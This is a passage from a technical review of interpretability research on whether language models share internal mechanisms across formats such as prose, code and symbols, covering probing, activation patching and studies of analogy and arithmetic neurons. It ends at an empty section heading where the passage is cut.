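Probing tests whether a model's activity contains a certain piece of information. Suppose a researcher records the last vector for 1,000 schedules in prose, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from each vector whether the salad or the dressing takes longer. The probe usually multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If it works on new schedules, the information is there. If it also works on graphs without further training, the model stores the information in a similar way in both formats. But the model may never use the information, and the probe may have picked up something else, such as which dish the text mentions first.

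Representational similarity analysis compares whole patterns of activity. The researcher measures how similar the activity is for each pair of prompts and checks what the similar pairs have in common. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here are invented values for two problems, P and Q, each written as prose and as a graph:

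| Pair | Similarity | Same problem | Same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P prose, Q prose | 0.9 | no | yes |
| P graph, Q graph | 0.8 | no | yes |
| P prose, P graph | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Q prose, Q graph | 0.5 | yes | no |
| P prose, Q graph | 0.2 | no | no |
| Q prose, P graph | 0.1 | no | no |

A strong effect of format on a model's internal activity can hide a weaker effect of the problem. The rank correlation between similarity and sharing a format is 0.83. The correlation between similarity and sharing a problem is zero, because the two pairs that share a problem fall in the middle of the ranking. The activity still reflects the problem, since among pairs with different formats, the similarity is at least 0.5 if the problem is the same and at most 0.2 if it isn't.

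Both of these methods are correlational, whereas activation patching is causal because it changes the activity and measures the effect on the answer. In the original salad problem, the salad takes 30 minutes, the dressing 10 and the serving 5, so the answer is 35. In another version, the salad takes 10 minutes, the dressing 40 and the serving 20, so the answer is 60. The researcher copies some of the activity from this second version into a run on the original. If the model now answers 60, the copied activity probably carried the final answer, which doesn't reveal any step of the procedure. If it answers 15, the activity carried the result of one step, that the dressing is slower, and the model combined this with the original durations (10 + 5).

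Ablation is a related causal test. It removes a component's contribution, often by replacing its activity with an average, to see whether the model can still solve the problem without it.

### Arithmetic as symbols, stories and Python

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) used probing and patching to study how three Llama-3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, solve arithmetic problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. These models represent every whole number up to 999 as a single token, so they produce the whole answer in one step. The results below are for the largest model, but the smaller ones showed the same pattern.

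From layer 19 onwards, probes could decode the answer from the last vector more than half the time in all three formats, and their accuracy peaked at over 92%. The answer therefore emerges at the same depth whatever the format. But each format had its own probe, so this doesn't show that the model encodes the answer the same way in each.

To find the neurons responsible, Naganna and colleagues took problems the model had solved and replaced the activity of one neuron at a time with its activity on an altered prompt. The more this changed the probability of the right answer, the more important the neuron. They first used a faster approximation to choose 2,000 neurons per layer to test. They then ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those near the top of all three rankings. The overlap between the rankings was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and shrank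 as less important neurons were included, whereas it would have kept growing if the rankings were unrelated.

In a keep-only test, the researchers kept the shared neurons and replaced the activity of all other neurons in the later layers with averages. Keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to bring the model close to its normal performance on addition and subtraction, while performance on multiplication and division recovered more gradually. In a knockout test, they ablated only the shared neurons, and performance quickly collapsed. Ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

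These tests left the attention heads and the first half of the layers intact. Those parts process the problem and move the numbers to the end of the prompt, and they could work quite differently for each format. The shared neurons are therefore enough for only the last stage of the calculation.

### Repairing a failed calculation

Naganna and colleagues tested problems that the model solved in one format but got wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Activity from either Python or word problems corrected over 97% of the failures in symbolic addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. For division, activity from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, but activity from Python gave less consistent results. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of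 the failures. They conclude that most failures across formats come from the wrong activity in shared neurons, rather than from separate circuits.

But the repair may work because the copied activity already contains the answer. Suppose the model correctly computes 17 × 23 = 391 in Python but fails in symbols. The activity is copied from the position just before the model writes "391", and from layers that include those where a probe can already read the number. A run that receives this activity may give the right answer without doing any multiplication. The random-neuron control can't rule this out, because random neurons wouldn't carry the answer.

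Naganna and colleagues also defined a control with mismatched operands, the numbers that go into the calculation. It copies activity from a different problem, such as 12 × 14 = 168, into the failed run on 17 × 23. The model's answer could then mean several things:

- An answer of 168 suggests that the neurons carry the finished result.
- An answer of 391 means that the neurons supplied something general, such as a readiness to multiply, and the model did the rest with its own numbers. This would be strong evidence that the failure came from the wrong state of a shared circuit.
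- Any other answer suggests that the repair depended on having the right operands. It leaves open whether the neurons carried the result or only parts of it.

The researchers score each condition by how often the model correctly answers the problem it had failed. That score would detect an answer of 391, but it wouldn't distinguish 168 from any other wrong answer. They discuss results only for the matched and random conditions, so the question remains open. Another useful control would be to have the model repeat the number 391 without doing any arithmetic. If activity from that run also repaired the multiplication, the neurons would mainly be involved in writing numbers.

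Even if the neurons only encode answers, the result shows that the later layers use those answers in the same way whether the problem is written in Python, as a story or in symbols. The formats therefore share some processing, but much less than they would if the model solved all three with the same procedure.

The shared neurons also do not carry out a general method of calculation. Nikankin and colleagues, whose earlier work the study builds on, describe arithmetic in these models as a "bag of heuristics". For 38 + 47, one neuron might favour results between 80 and 90 and another results that end in 5. Neither adds the numbers, but together they single out 85. Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons for addition by the patterns they respond to or promote. Nearly four in five labels described the result rather than the operands, which fits the suspicion that the neurons carry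 answers.

The neurons' roles are similar across formats but often not identical. For addition, 54% of the labelled neurons had the same labels in all three formats, compared with 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operations, the share was between 20% and 25%, compared with about 1% to 2% with shuffled labels.

These results don't fit neatly under either explanation in the first section. A heuristic about numbers, such as favouring results that end in 5, doesn't depend on whether the problem is a story or a line of code. A model can therefore use the same parts in every format and still rely only on shortcuts.

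### Roles instead of words

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of copied answers by using prompts made of three-token series that follow one of two patterns. In ABA the third token repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. Each prompt contains two complete series and another that the model has to finish. The tokens are arbitrary, so the model can't rely on which words usually go together.

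With ordinary words and only one complete series, a pair of prompts might look like this:

```
ABA:  cat dog cat | sun map ?   →  sun
ABB:  dog cat cat | map sun ?   →  sun
```

Both complete series end in "cat", and the right answer to both prompts is "sun". The researcher copies the activity at the last "cat" from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the copied activity carries only the word "cat" or the answer "sun", the model's answer should stay the same. If it carries the pattern, the model should apply ABB to "sun map" and shift towards answering "map", which neither prompt would normally produce.

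Patching did move the model in this direction, and the researchers found three stages. In early layers, some attention heads mark each token by its role, A or B, according to which tokens match. In middle layers, other heads use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing token. In later layers, a third group looks up which token has that role in the current series. When the researchers ablated the most important heads in any of the groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. However, their patching score measures how far the model's preference shifts, not how often its answer changes.

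This resembles structure mapping more closely than the arithmetic heuristics do, because the model treats "cat" and "sun" as equivalent if they play the same role. The heads' output still contained some information about the tokens themselves. But a probe trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was over 98% accurate with a completely different set, so part of the activity must be nearly independent of which tokens are used.

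The study focused on Llama 3.1 70B and used 12 other models as additional checks. All the models that did well on the task had the three kinds of heads, while the older GPT-2 models did badly and showed no robust sign of the early stage. The researchers also found the three stages in letter-string puzzles and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. However, the heads that mattered for the word analogies were largely different from those for the other tasks. The model seems to repeat a strategy with different heads rather than apply one procedure to every task.

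Such a mechanism can exist before the model uses it reliably. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traced the same three stages as the number of examples in the prompt grew. Patching activity from prompts with a different number of examples into one-example prompts raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Patches from the middle stage even worked between prompts that shared no tokens. But good performance doesn't prove that a model has the mechanism. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models that solved such problems without it.

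These results all come from changing words within one format. The heads that predict the missing role are almost the same as those that produce function vectors (the two scores correlate at 0.86), and function vectors depend heavily on format.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

A function vector is the combined output of a few attention heads, and it represents the task that a set of examples illustrates. If researchers take the function vector from a list of antonyms and add it to the model's activity on the prompt "fast:", the model may answer "slow" even though the prompt contains no examples.

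Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether these vectors stay the same when the format changes. They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families on seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect. Each relation appeared as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

Researchers found the attention heads behind function vectors by patching. One intact prompt gave the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small" and ended with the query "clean". A scrambled version replaced the examples with "house → cold" and "eagle → small", which have no consistent relation. The researchers copied a head's average output on intact prompts into the scrambled run and measured how much more likely "dirty" became.

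The resulting function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open and multiple-choice formats. But vectors for different relations in the same type of format were very similar (0.90 on average). The researchers therefore also looked for heads whose activity was similar for the same relation across formats. They call the combined output of these heads a concept vector.

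Hardly any of the heads near the top of one ranking were also near the top of the other:

| Model | Shared among top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The rankings overlap more than expected by chance. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about two, and these share six. But the heads that most affect the answer are clearly not the ones that represent the relation most consistently.

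Selecting heads for their consistency makes it likely that concept vectors will look consistent, so a more independent test is what they do to new prompts. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and only 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector taken from one of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points:

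| Format the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and the bracket begins a multiple-choice answer such as "(d)". So the function vector also carries the format of the prompts it came from, while the concept vector mainly carries the relation. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms when the examples were in Spanish, so they don't simply represent "antonym in English".

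However, concept vectors usually had a smaller effect than function vectors when the formats matched, and they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The researchers also had to multiply the vectors by 10 or 15 to get the best results. Results at that strength show that the model can respond to a concept vector, but not that it normally relies on one.

The heads behind function vectors still have some effect across formats. When the researchers copied average activity from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open questions in English, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. An average over many prompts can't contain the answer to a particular question, so it must have carried information about the task. In the other direction, the effect was only 0.02. Vectors that are nearly at right angles can therefore still work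 in each other's place, perhaps because later layers respond to a small part that the vectors share.

### No common "next"

The stable concept vectors may be limited to relations between word meanings. An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), looked for a common internal representation of "previous" and "next" in two Llama models. The tasks included continuing familiar lists, such as Monday to Tuesday, and picking the item before or after a star in a row of symbols and words.

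Llama 3.1 70B was 98% accurate on familiar lists and 62% on the tasks with the star. But no attention head represented "next" and "previous" consistently across tasks. The best correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as antonym and category. The model seems to have had several ways of finding the next item, each specific to one kind of list.

This fits the trouble models of that generation had with shuffled alphabets. On letter-string problems that required the next letter, the same model's accuracy fell from 35% in the ordinary alphabet to 10% when two letters had moved and to zero when ten had. The study doesn't show that the lack of a common representation caused this drop. Its method also detects only linear patterns, and the model could represent "next" in a more complicated way.

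The earlier study also found that concept vectors could represent the correct relation even when the model's answer was wrong. For example, a model might represent the relation as "antonym" but output the wrong word. The model may not have learned the right word, so a wrong answer isn't always a failure to use the relation.

### Ten directions out of thousands

If format dominates a model's activity, the part shared across formats may be small and easy to miss. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for this shared part using 18 concepts, such as set intersection, modular arithmetic and the logical rule modus ponens. They wrote three instances of each concept in six formats: English, French, Chinese, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. In English, the modus ponens example was that rain makes the ground wet, it is raining, and therefore the ground is wet. In mathematical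 notation, it was P → Q, P ⊢ Q. Yuan and Su recorded the last vector for each text in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

Similarity in activity correlated more strongly with format (0.43 to 0.53) than with concept (0.10 to 0.20). Even so, a probe trained on one format correctly identified the concept in another 33% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The logic circuits that clustered tightly by format might also share information about concepts across formats.

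To isolate the shared part, Yuan and Su averaged the activity for each concept over all six formats, which largely cancelled out the differences between formats. They then found the ten directions in which these averages differed most. A direction is a particular mix of the numbers in the vector, and the ten together define a subspace. Within this subspace, the correlation for concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the correlation for format fell to 0.12 or less.

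Some of this improvement comes from the method itself, which picks out differences between concepts. But the subspace also worked for concepts the researchers had left out when constructing it. With nine left out, probes named concepts correctly 29% to 36% of the time in the three models with detailed results. The researchers put chance at 5.6%, although it would be 11% if the probe had only those nine to choose from.

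Patching was meant to show that the subspace matters to the model. The researchers took the difference between two runs, kept only the part that lay along the ten directions, and added it to one of the runs:

patched = target + BᵀB(source − target)

B contains the ten directions. Suppose a vector had just two numbers, one for format and one for concept, and the subspace covered only the concept. Patching a source of (−3, 2) into a target of (5, 1) would then give (5, 2), which keeps the target's format and takes over the source's concept. The researchers counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

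| What they copied | Top ten tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | about 99% |
| The ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| The ten directions with the most overall variation | 60–74% |
| The whole vector | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su describe the 90% to 96% preservation as evidence that the subspace is sufficient for reasoning across formats. But random directions preserve even more of the output, because changing them does almost nothing. The source and target also expressed the same concept, so the patch should hardly change the output whether the ten directions carry that concept or nothing important. High preservation shows that the patch is compatible with the other format, but not that the model uses these directions to reason.

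The ablation results are more useful. Removing the ten directions changed the model's predicted probabilities by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.05 to 0.43, where zero means no change. The directions have some effect, but removing just five format directions had a larger one, from 0.70 to 2.02. A more direct test would patch in a different concept, such as replacing set difference with set intersection, and check whether the model's continuation changes to match.

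It's also unclear how much reasoning these models were doing. Each text already contains its conclusion, so they only had to read it. Some formats also name the concept, since the Python function is called `modus_ponens` and the structured version includes "Rule: MP". The models could have recognised that two texts are about modus ponens without applying it.

The researchers also found that copying the whole vector from English preserved 65% to 73% of the most likely next tokens in mathematical notation but only 16% to 22% in Python. They suggest that models separate texts that describe reasoning from code that carries it out. However, copying from English to Chinese preserved only 27% to 50%, even though both are prose. Differences in which tokens usually come next in each format may explain these results at least as well.

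### Analogies between facts and between stories

Studies of explicit analogies come closer to what Gentner means by mapping. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) gave three models problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They used only analogies for which the model had learned both facts but couldn't produce the answer without the first pair.

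When the researchers stopped the end of the prompt from receiving information directly from "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers, the model performed worse. Cutting off "*Persuasion*" made little difference, probably because the model had already combined the title with its author. The researchers also inserted the recorded vectors into another prompt that led the model to state the relation. They recovered "author of" much more often when the original answer had been right. This prompt also named the other half of the pair, so the model may sometimes have worked out the relation anew.

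Two repairs suggest that models can fail either to find a relation or to apply it. The researchers first replaced the opening pair with one that had the same relation and came from a problem the model had solved. This corrected 32% to 38% of the failures. For the rest, they copied activity from the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which corrected 26% to 38% of them. In those cases the relation was apparently available but didn't reach the part of the prompt where it was needed. The 26% to 38% range is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the best of many layer combinations.

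For analogies between stories, the models had to choose which of two short stories was analogous to a third. One had the same structure but few words in common with it, while the other shared many of its nouns. Lee and colleagues measured how well the activity for two stories lined up. They matched each token with the most similar token in the other story and counted the matches that were mutual:

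alignment = mutual best matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

If the shorter story has 20 tokens and eight of them have a mutual match, the score is 0.4. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly, the original story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the difference was much smaller, and the original story often aligned better with the distractor.

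This is the most direct internal sign of one-to-one mapping, but it is correlational. Some pairs may have clearer parallels, which would make them easier both to align and to answer. The score also doesn't measure parallel connectivity. A model could match "house" with "lungs" and "water" with "air" without matching what the water does to the house with what the air does to the lungs.

A probe could also distinguish the analogous stories from the distractors, with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. It might have relied partly on how many nouns each pair shared, because the researchers chose the distractors for their similar nouns. Patching the matches between stories would be a better test. If the model has matched "house" with "lungs", changing the house's role in the original story should change the model's inferences about the lungs.

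### How shared parts and format effects fit together

The Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 97% of the multiplications in Python, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems, yet many of the same neurons were important for the answers in all three formats. These findings could both be true if most errors happen before the shared neurons are used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared computation gives the right answer 98% of the time when it receives the right operands and operation. If the model identifies these correctly in 99% of Python problems and 67% of word problems, it will solve 97% and 66% of them, and the whole gap will come from how accurately it reads each format.

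Copying the finished answer from a successful run into a failed one doesn't show where the error happened, because it fixes the output whether the model misread a number or multiplied incorrectly. To locate the error, researchers could copy only the activity that represents the operands. If the model then gets the right answer, it could already multiply but had misread the problem.

The format can also influence a model's answer even when the model interprets the problem correctly. The function vector from French antonyms contains both "give the opposite" and something like "answer in French", and both affect the output. In other cases, the model has the relevant information but doesn't pass it on, as when Lee and colleagues had to copy the relation to the word "as". This is a little like the students who remembered the story of the general but didn't think to apply it to the tumour.

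The middle position from the first section predicts that a model's activity differs between formats while it reads a problem and is shared across them later. The results partly support this. In all five models Yuan and Su studied, neurons that respond about equally to every format were most common in the middle layers. Activity differed more between formats in the early layers, where the model reads the text, and in the late layers, where it prepares its output.

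Structure mapping also predicts that patching, or copying internal activity from one prompt into another, will change the answer as the procedure requires even when the prompts have different formats. The best evidence is that average activity from multiple-choice prompts helped models answer open questions, but the task was finding antonyms, which takes only one step. The ABA patches changed answers as the pattern requires, but both prompts had the same format. None of these studies tested copying an intermediate result, such as which branch of a schedule is slower, from a prose prompt into a graph prompt.

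Most of these experiments also studied models that answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. A model that does write out its reasoning can translate a graph or a Python function into ordinary sentences and work from those. Its procedure would then be the same for every format, even if its internal activity while reading differs greatly from one format to another.

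## Training conditions that produce shared structure

A finished model can contain parts that work for several formats or tasks, but studying it doesn't show which features of the training data produced them. To find out, researchers train small networks on artificial data they fully control, or compare copies of a larger model saved at different points in training. Four studies from 2026 suggest that the order, variety and frequency of the training data all affect whether and how soon a network learns a shared structure.

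### An analogy made of symbols

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced analogy to a puzzle with arbitrary symbols. The standard version has 20 entities in two categories of ten. Every ordered pair of entities in the first category gets a relation drawn at random from 10,000. The second category copies this pattern, so if A has relation 57 to B, then A's partner in the second category has relation 57 to B's partner.

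The network trains on three kinds of fact:

- An atomic fact gives the relation between two entities in the same category.
- A compositional fact chains two relations. Starting from A, for example, relation 57 followed by relation 903 leads to C.
- An analogical fact names an entity's partner, using a special symbol f that means "the partner of".

Minegishi and colleagues held back a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the analogical ones for testing. To answer a held-back analogical question, the network must output the entity in the second category that plays the same role as the given entity, a pair that was not in its training data. With ten entities per category, there are only ten analogical facts, so each standard run tests only one, and the results average only three runs.

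A one-layer transformer first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain relations, and only later solved analogies. Solving analogies was also the most fragile ability. It never appeared when there were only 100 relations, or when the researchers held back 90% of the partner facts. With 1,000 relations, the network learned to solve analogies but lost the ability with further training. Removing many of the atomic facts stopped the network from solving analogies but hardly affected chaining. It also got worse at analogies when the researchers randomly changed some relations in one category, so that the two categories no longer matched exactly.

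The number of relations probably matters because it determines how well each relation shows which entities correspond across categories. Ten entities form only 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 possible relations, nearly every relation that appears in a category appears there only once. If the same relation appears once in each category, it shows which entities correspond. With 100 relations, many pairs within a category share the same relation, so the correspondence is ambiguous.

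The task is easier than matching a story with a graph because both categories use the same symbols for their relations. A sceptic could say that two facts sharing a rare symbol are similar on the surface.

### Measuring how well two categories line up

The network stores a vector for each entity, called its embedding. To measure how close partners' embeddings are, Minegishi and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

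E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the embedding of entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are partners and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore the sum of the squared distances between partners.

Suppose that the three steps of the salad problem are one category and their nodes in the code version are the other. To keep the numbers small, each embedding has only two. Step 1 is at (0, 0), step 2 at (0, 2) and step 3 at (3, 1). The table gives three possible arrangements of the nodes, counting each pair of partners once. (The published formula counts each pair in both directions, which doubles the totals.)

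| Arrangement | Node 639 (step 1) | Node 339 (step 2) | Node 621 (step 3) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not aligned | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 10 + 5 + 13 = 28 |
| Aligned and close | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Aligned but far apart | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (6, 1) | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |

In the second arrangement, adding (1, 0) to any step gives its node. Similarly, the trained network's attention head copied information about the entity to the position of f, and adding the vector for f gave approximately the partner's vector. The same shift then works for every pair, including one that never appeared in training.

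The energy fell substantially before the network began to solve analogies, and it rose again in the network that later lost the ability. But low energy and good alignment can each occur without the other. In the third arrangement, adding (3, 0) finds every partner, yet the energy is almost as high as with no alignment. Halving all the coordinates in the first arrangement would cut its energy from 28 to 7 without aligning anything. Minegishi and colleagues therefore also measured whether the step from an entity to its partner points in the same direction as f, and this measure rose together with success on analogies. They acknowledge that the evidence is still mostly correlational.

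### Similarities first, attributes second

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved in *Feature Resemblance* that the order of training can determine whether a network draws an analogy. Suppose a model learns that chairs are used for resting, that sofas are used for resting, and that sofas are furniture. It draws the analogy if it concludes that chairs are furniture. They count only whether the attribute carries over from sofas to chairs, so the conclusion doesn't have to be true. In another example, the model learns that a pika has feathers and is a bird, although real pikas are mammals.

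The theorems concern a simplified one-layer transformer. If it learns all three facts together, or the two facts about resting first, its internal representations of "chair" and "sofa" end up pointing in almost the same direction. It then applies what it learns about sofas to chairs, and answers every test question correctly. If it instead learns that chairs are for resting and sofas are furniture, and only afterwards that sofas are for resting, it still learns all three facts but does no better than chance on the test.

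The difference arises early in training, when each fact pushes an item's representation towards the required answer. Suppose "resting" pushes it towards (1, 0) and "furniture" towards (0, 1). If the facts about resting come first, both chair and sofa move towards (1, 0), and their cosine similarity is close to 1. In the reverse order, chair moves towards (1, 0) and sofa towards (0, 1), so their similarity is close to 0. The network can learn the remaining fact by adjusting its final layer, without bringing the two representations together.

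The proof partly builds in this failure, because it freezes the earlier layer during the second phase. But the reverse order also failed in experiments that trained the whole network throughout. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the attribute carried over:

| Model | All facts together | Similarities first | Attributes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, artificial data | 100 | 100 | 0 |
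| GPT-2, artificial data | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 1B, pretrained | 73 | 86 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, pretrained | 85 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen3 8B, pretrained | 84 | 75 | 34 |

The pretrained models are a weaker test because they had surely read about chairs and sofas and may have already known some of the answers. The results don't include their scores from before the extra training. The similarities between their internal representations also fit the theory only loosely. In Llama, the paired items were slightly more similar after joint training than after learning similarities first (0.82 against 0.80), but the attribute carried over less often. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, similarities across the whole representation differed less between training orders. The predicted pattern emerged when Xu and colleagues kept only the strongest fifth of the activations at certain positions.

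Their theory also covers two-step inferences, such as getting from A to C by way of B. A network that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" doesn't automatically treat B in an answer and B in a question as the same thing. GPT-2 made 99.7% of these inferences when its training included examples that linked B to itself, and none without them. Something similar may explain why Wu and colleagues' models transferred better between programming languages after training on equivalent programs, which also provide an explicit link.

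### Why the theorem doesn't explain graphs before prose

This theorem doesn't fit well with the schedules of Lin and colleagues, whose small model did much better on prose after training on graphs and then prose than after the reverse order. Their graph stage taught a procedure and never linked a particular graph to a story, so it doesn't correspond to learning that chairs and sofas have the same use. Training on everything together also works in the theory, but mixing graphs and prose did badly in their experiment.

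The theorem also assumes supervised training, but when Lin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, training on graphs brought almost no benefit. Accuracy on prose problems was 24.9% after two passes through the graph problems followed by two through the prose problems, compared with 24.4% after four passes through the prose problems. With reinforcement learning on graphs and then distillation on prose, accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 78.2% when both stages used reinforcement learning. Their order effect therefore probably has more to do with reinforcement learning than with the mechanism in the theorem.

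*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the problem of formats. It found that identical training on new facts led to different results depending on which forms of request the model had practised earlier. Even a little practice with a form helped the model retrieve facts it had never seen in that form. This is consistent with the model storing each fact once but having to learn each way of being asked for it. However, retrieving a fact is much simpler than carrying out a procedure.

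### How many tasks a network has to see

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied how the number of training tasks affects what a network learns. Each task was a Markov chain that moved at random between ten states, with probabilities that depended only on the current state. The network received a sequence of states from one chain and had to predict the next state.

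The network can predict the next state in two ways. It can count transitions in the sequence itself. If state C has led to F six times and to A twice, the network predicts F with a probability of about 75%. Counting works for any chain. Alternatively, the network can identify which of its training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues call this memorising, although the sequence may be new. On a familiar chain, memorising needs a shorter sequence than counting to predict well, but it fails on a new chain.

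| Number of training chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorises the chains and never learns to count transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns to count transitions, but eventually switches to memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | It learns to count transitions and continues to do so |

The lower threshold depends on a race between a circuit that counts and one that memorises. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while the memorising circuit takes longer as the number grows. With 94 chains, some runs learned to count early and others never did, though they differed only in their random starting values. Two interventions by Gibson and colleagues are strong evidence for the race. Slowing the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and telling the network which chain each sequence came from, which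 makes memorising faster, raised it about tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. Its value is less certain, because a network that still counts might switch to memorising after more training. Gibson and colleagues estimated it at 7,000 chains from how the delay before the switch grew with the number of chains. Another estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, was about 5,000.

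The change from memorising to generalising also occurs with other tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for drawing balls from urns and for linear regression. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test error rose during training with 10 training tasks but fell steadily with 100.

Generalization also depends on how much the training tasks differ from one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task corresponds to a point on a sphere, and the training tasks come from a cap around one pole. Networks solved tasks near the opposite pole only if the cap reached about 120 degrees from its centre (180 degrees would cover the whole sphere). By analogy, another thousand cooking schedules in prose would give a model more training problems but hardly widen their range.

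Repetition cannot replace variety in language models either. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models trained longer on the same statement of a fact could recall it and answer paraphrased questions, but did not consistently improve at applying it or combining it with other facts. Training on varied questions and paraphrases helped models use the fact more flexibly, even though the training included no examples of applying it.

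### Common and rare sentences, one mechanism

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, followed a language model as it learned from ordinary text, using Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object after "liked", such as "her". Linguists call this link between an early word and a later gap a filler-gap dependency.

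In a sample of English text, embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts, such as sentences that begin "Who the dancer is listening to is". Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching to measure how strongly information about the filler ("who" in this example) affected the model's next word. In embedded questions, the effect was close to its final strength by training step 4,000 of 143,000. In pseudo-clefts, it was still below its final strength at step 10,000. By the end of training, the same few attention heads in the middle layers were important for both.

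Frequency is a likely reason for the delay, but the two constructions also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't control how often each appeared in the training data. They also didn't test the model between step 10,000 and the end of training, so they don't know when the rarer construction caught up.

The shared heads also affect the model's judgments about whole sentences. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the output of three of these heads, accuracy on most filler-gap tests in BLiMP improved or stayed the same. These tests included kinds of gap that had not been used to find the heads. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also improved when other words separated the verb from its subject, so the heads may track long-distance links in general.

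Not every grammatical rule produced a shared mechanism. The words "any" and "ever" need a suitable context, such as a negative, a question or a condition. Kumon and Yanaka found that the model handled these contexts with different components, even though linguists often describe them as one phenomenon. They suggest that the meaning of each context plays a larger role here.

Rare constructions may partly build on common ones. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) tested whether a representation learned from one construction worked in another. According to the summary in *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), transfer ran mainly from common constructions, such as questions, to rare ones. However, the experiments used a method that is trained to find the relevant part of the model's activity. Kumon and Yanaka found that this method worked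 poorly on sentences with new vocabulary and structure, so the direction of transfer is less certain than the existence of shared heads.

### Different accounts for different stages

These studies suggest that structure mapping and frequency learning may describe different stages of training. At step 10,000, Pythia handled a common construction with a nearly finished mechanism and a rare one with a weaker version of it. A researcher who tested only that checkpoint would find a frequency effect and might conclude that the model had learned each construction separately. By the end of training, however, both constructions used the same attention heads. Some frequency effects in finished models could have a similar cause, if training stopped before the model had fully learned to handle rare inputs.

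More training can strengthen or weaken a shared structure, depending on the data. When trained on 1,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues' network learns a general method first and memorises the chains later, because recalling familiar chains predicts the training data better. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that their network similarly lost its ability to solve analogies because it fitted the training facts too closely.

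The effect of frequency also depends on what is being counted. Training on more distinct chains favoured the general method, while training longer on a limited set favoured memorising. But repetition can produce shared structure if the repeated facts show what two things have in common. When Xu and colleagues presented the similarity facts five times as often as the attribute facts, the alignment of paired items in a one-layer network rose from 0.67 to 0.94.

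### From artificial data to large models

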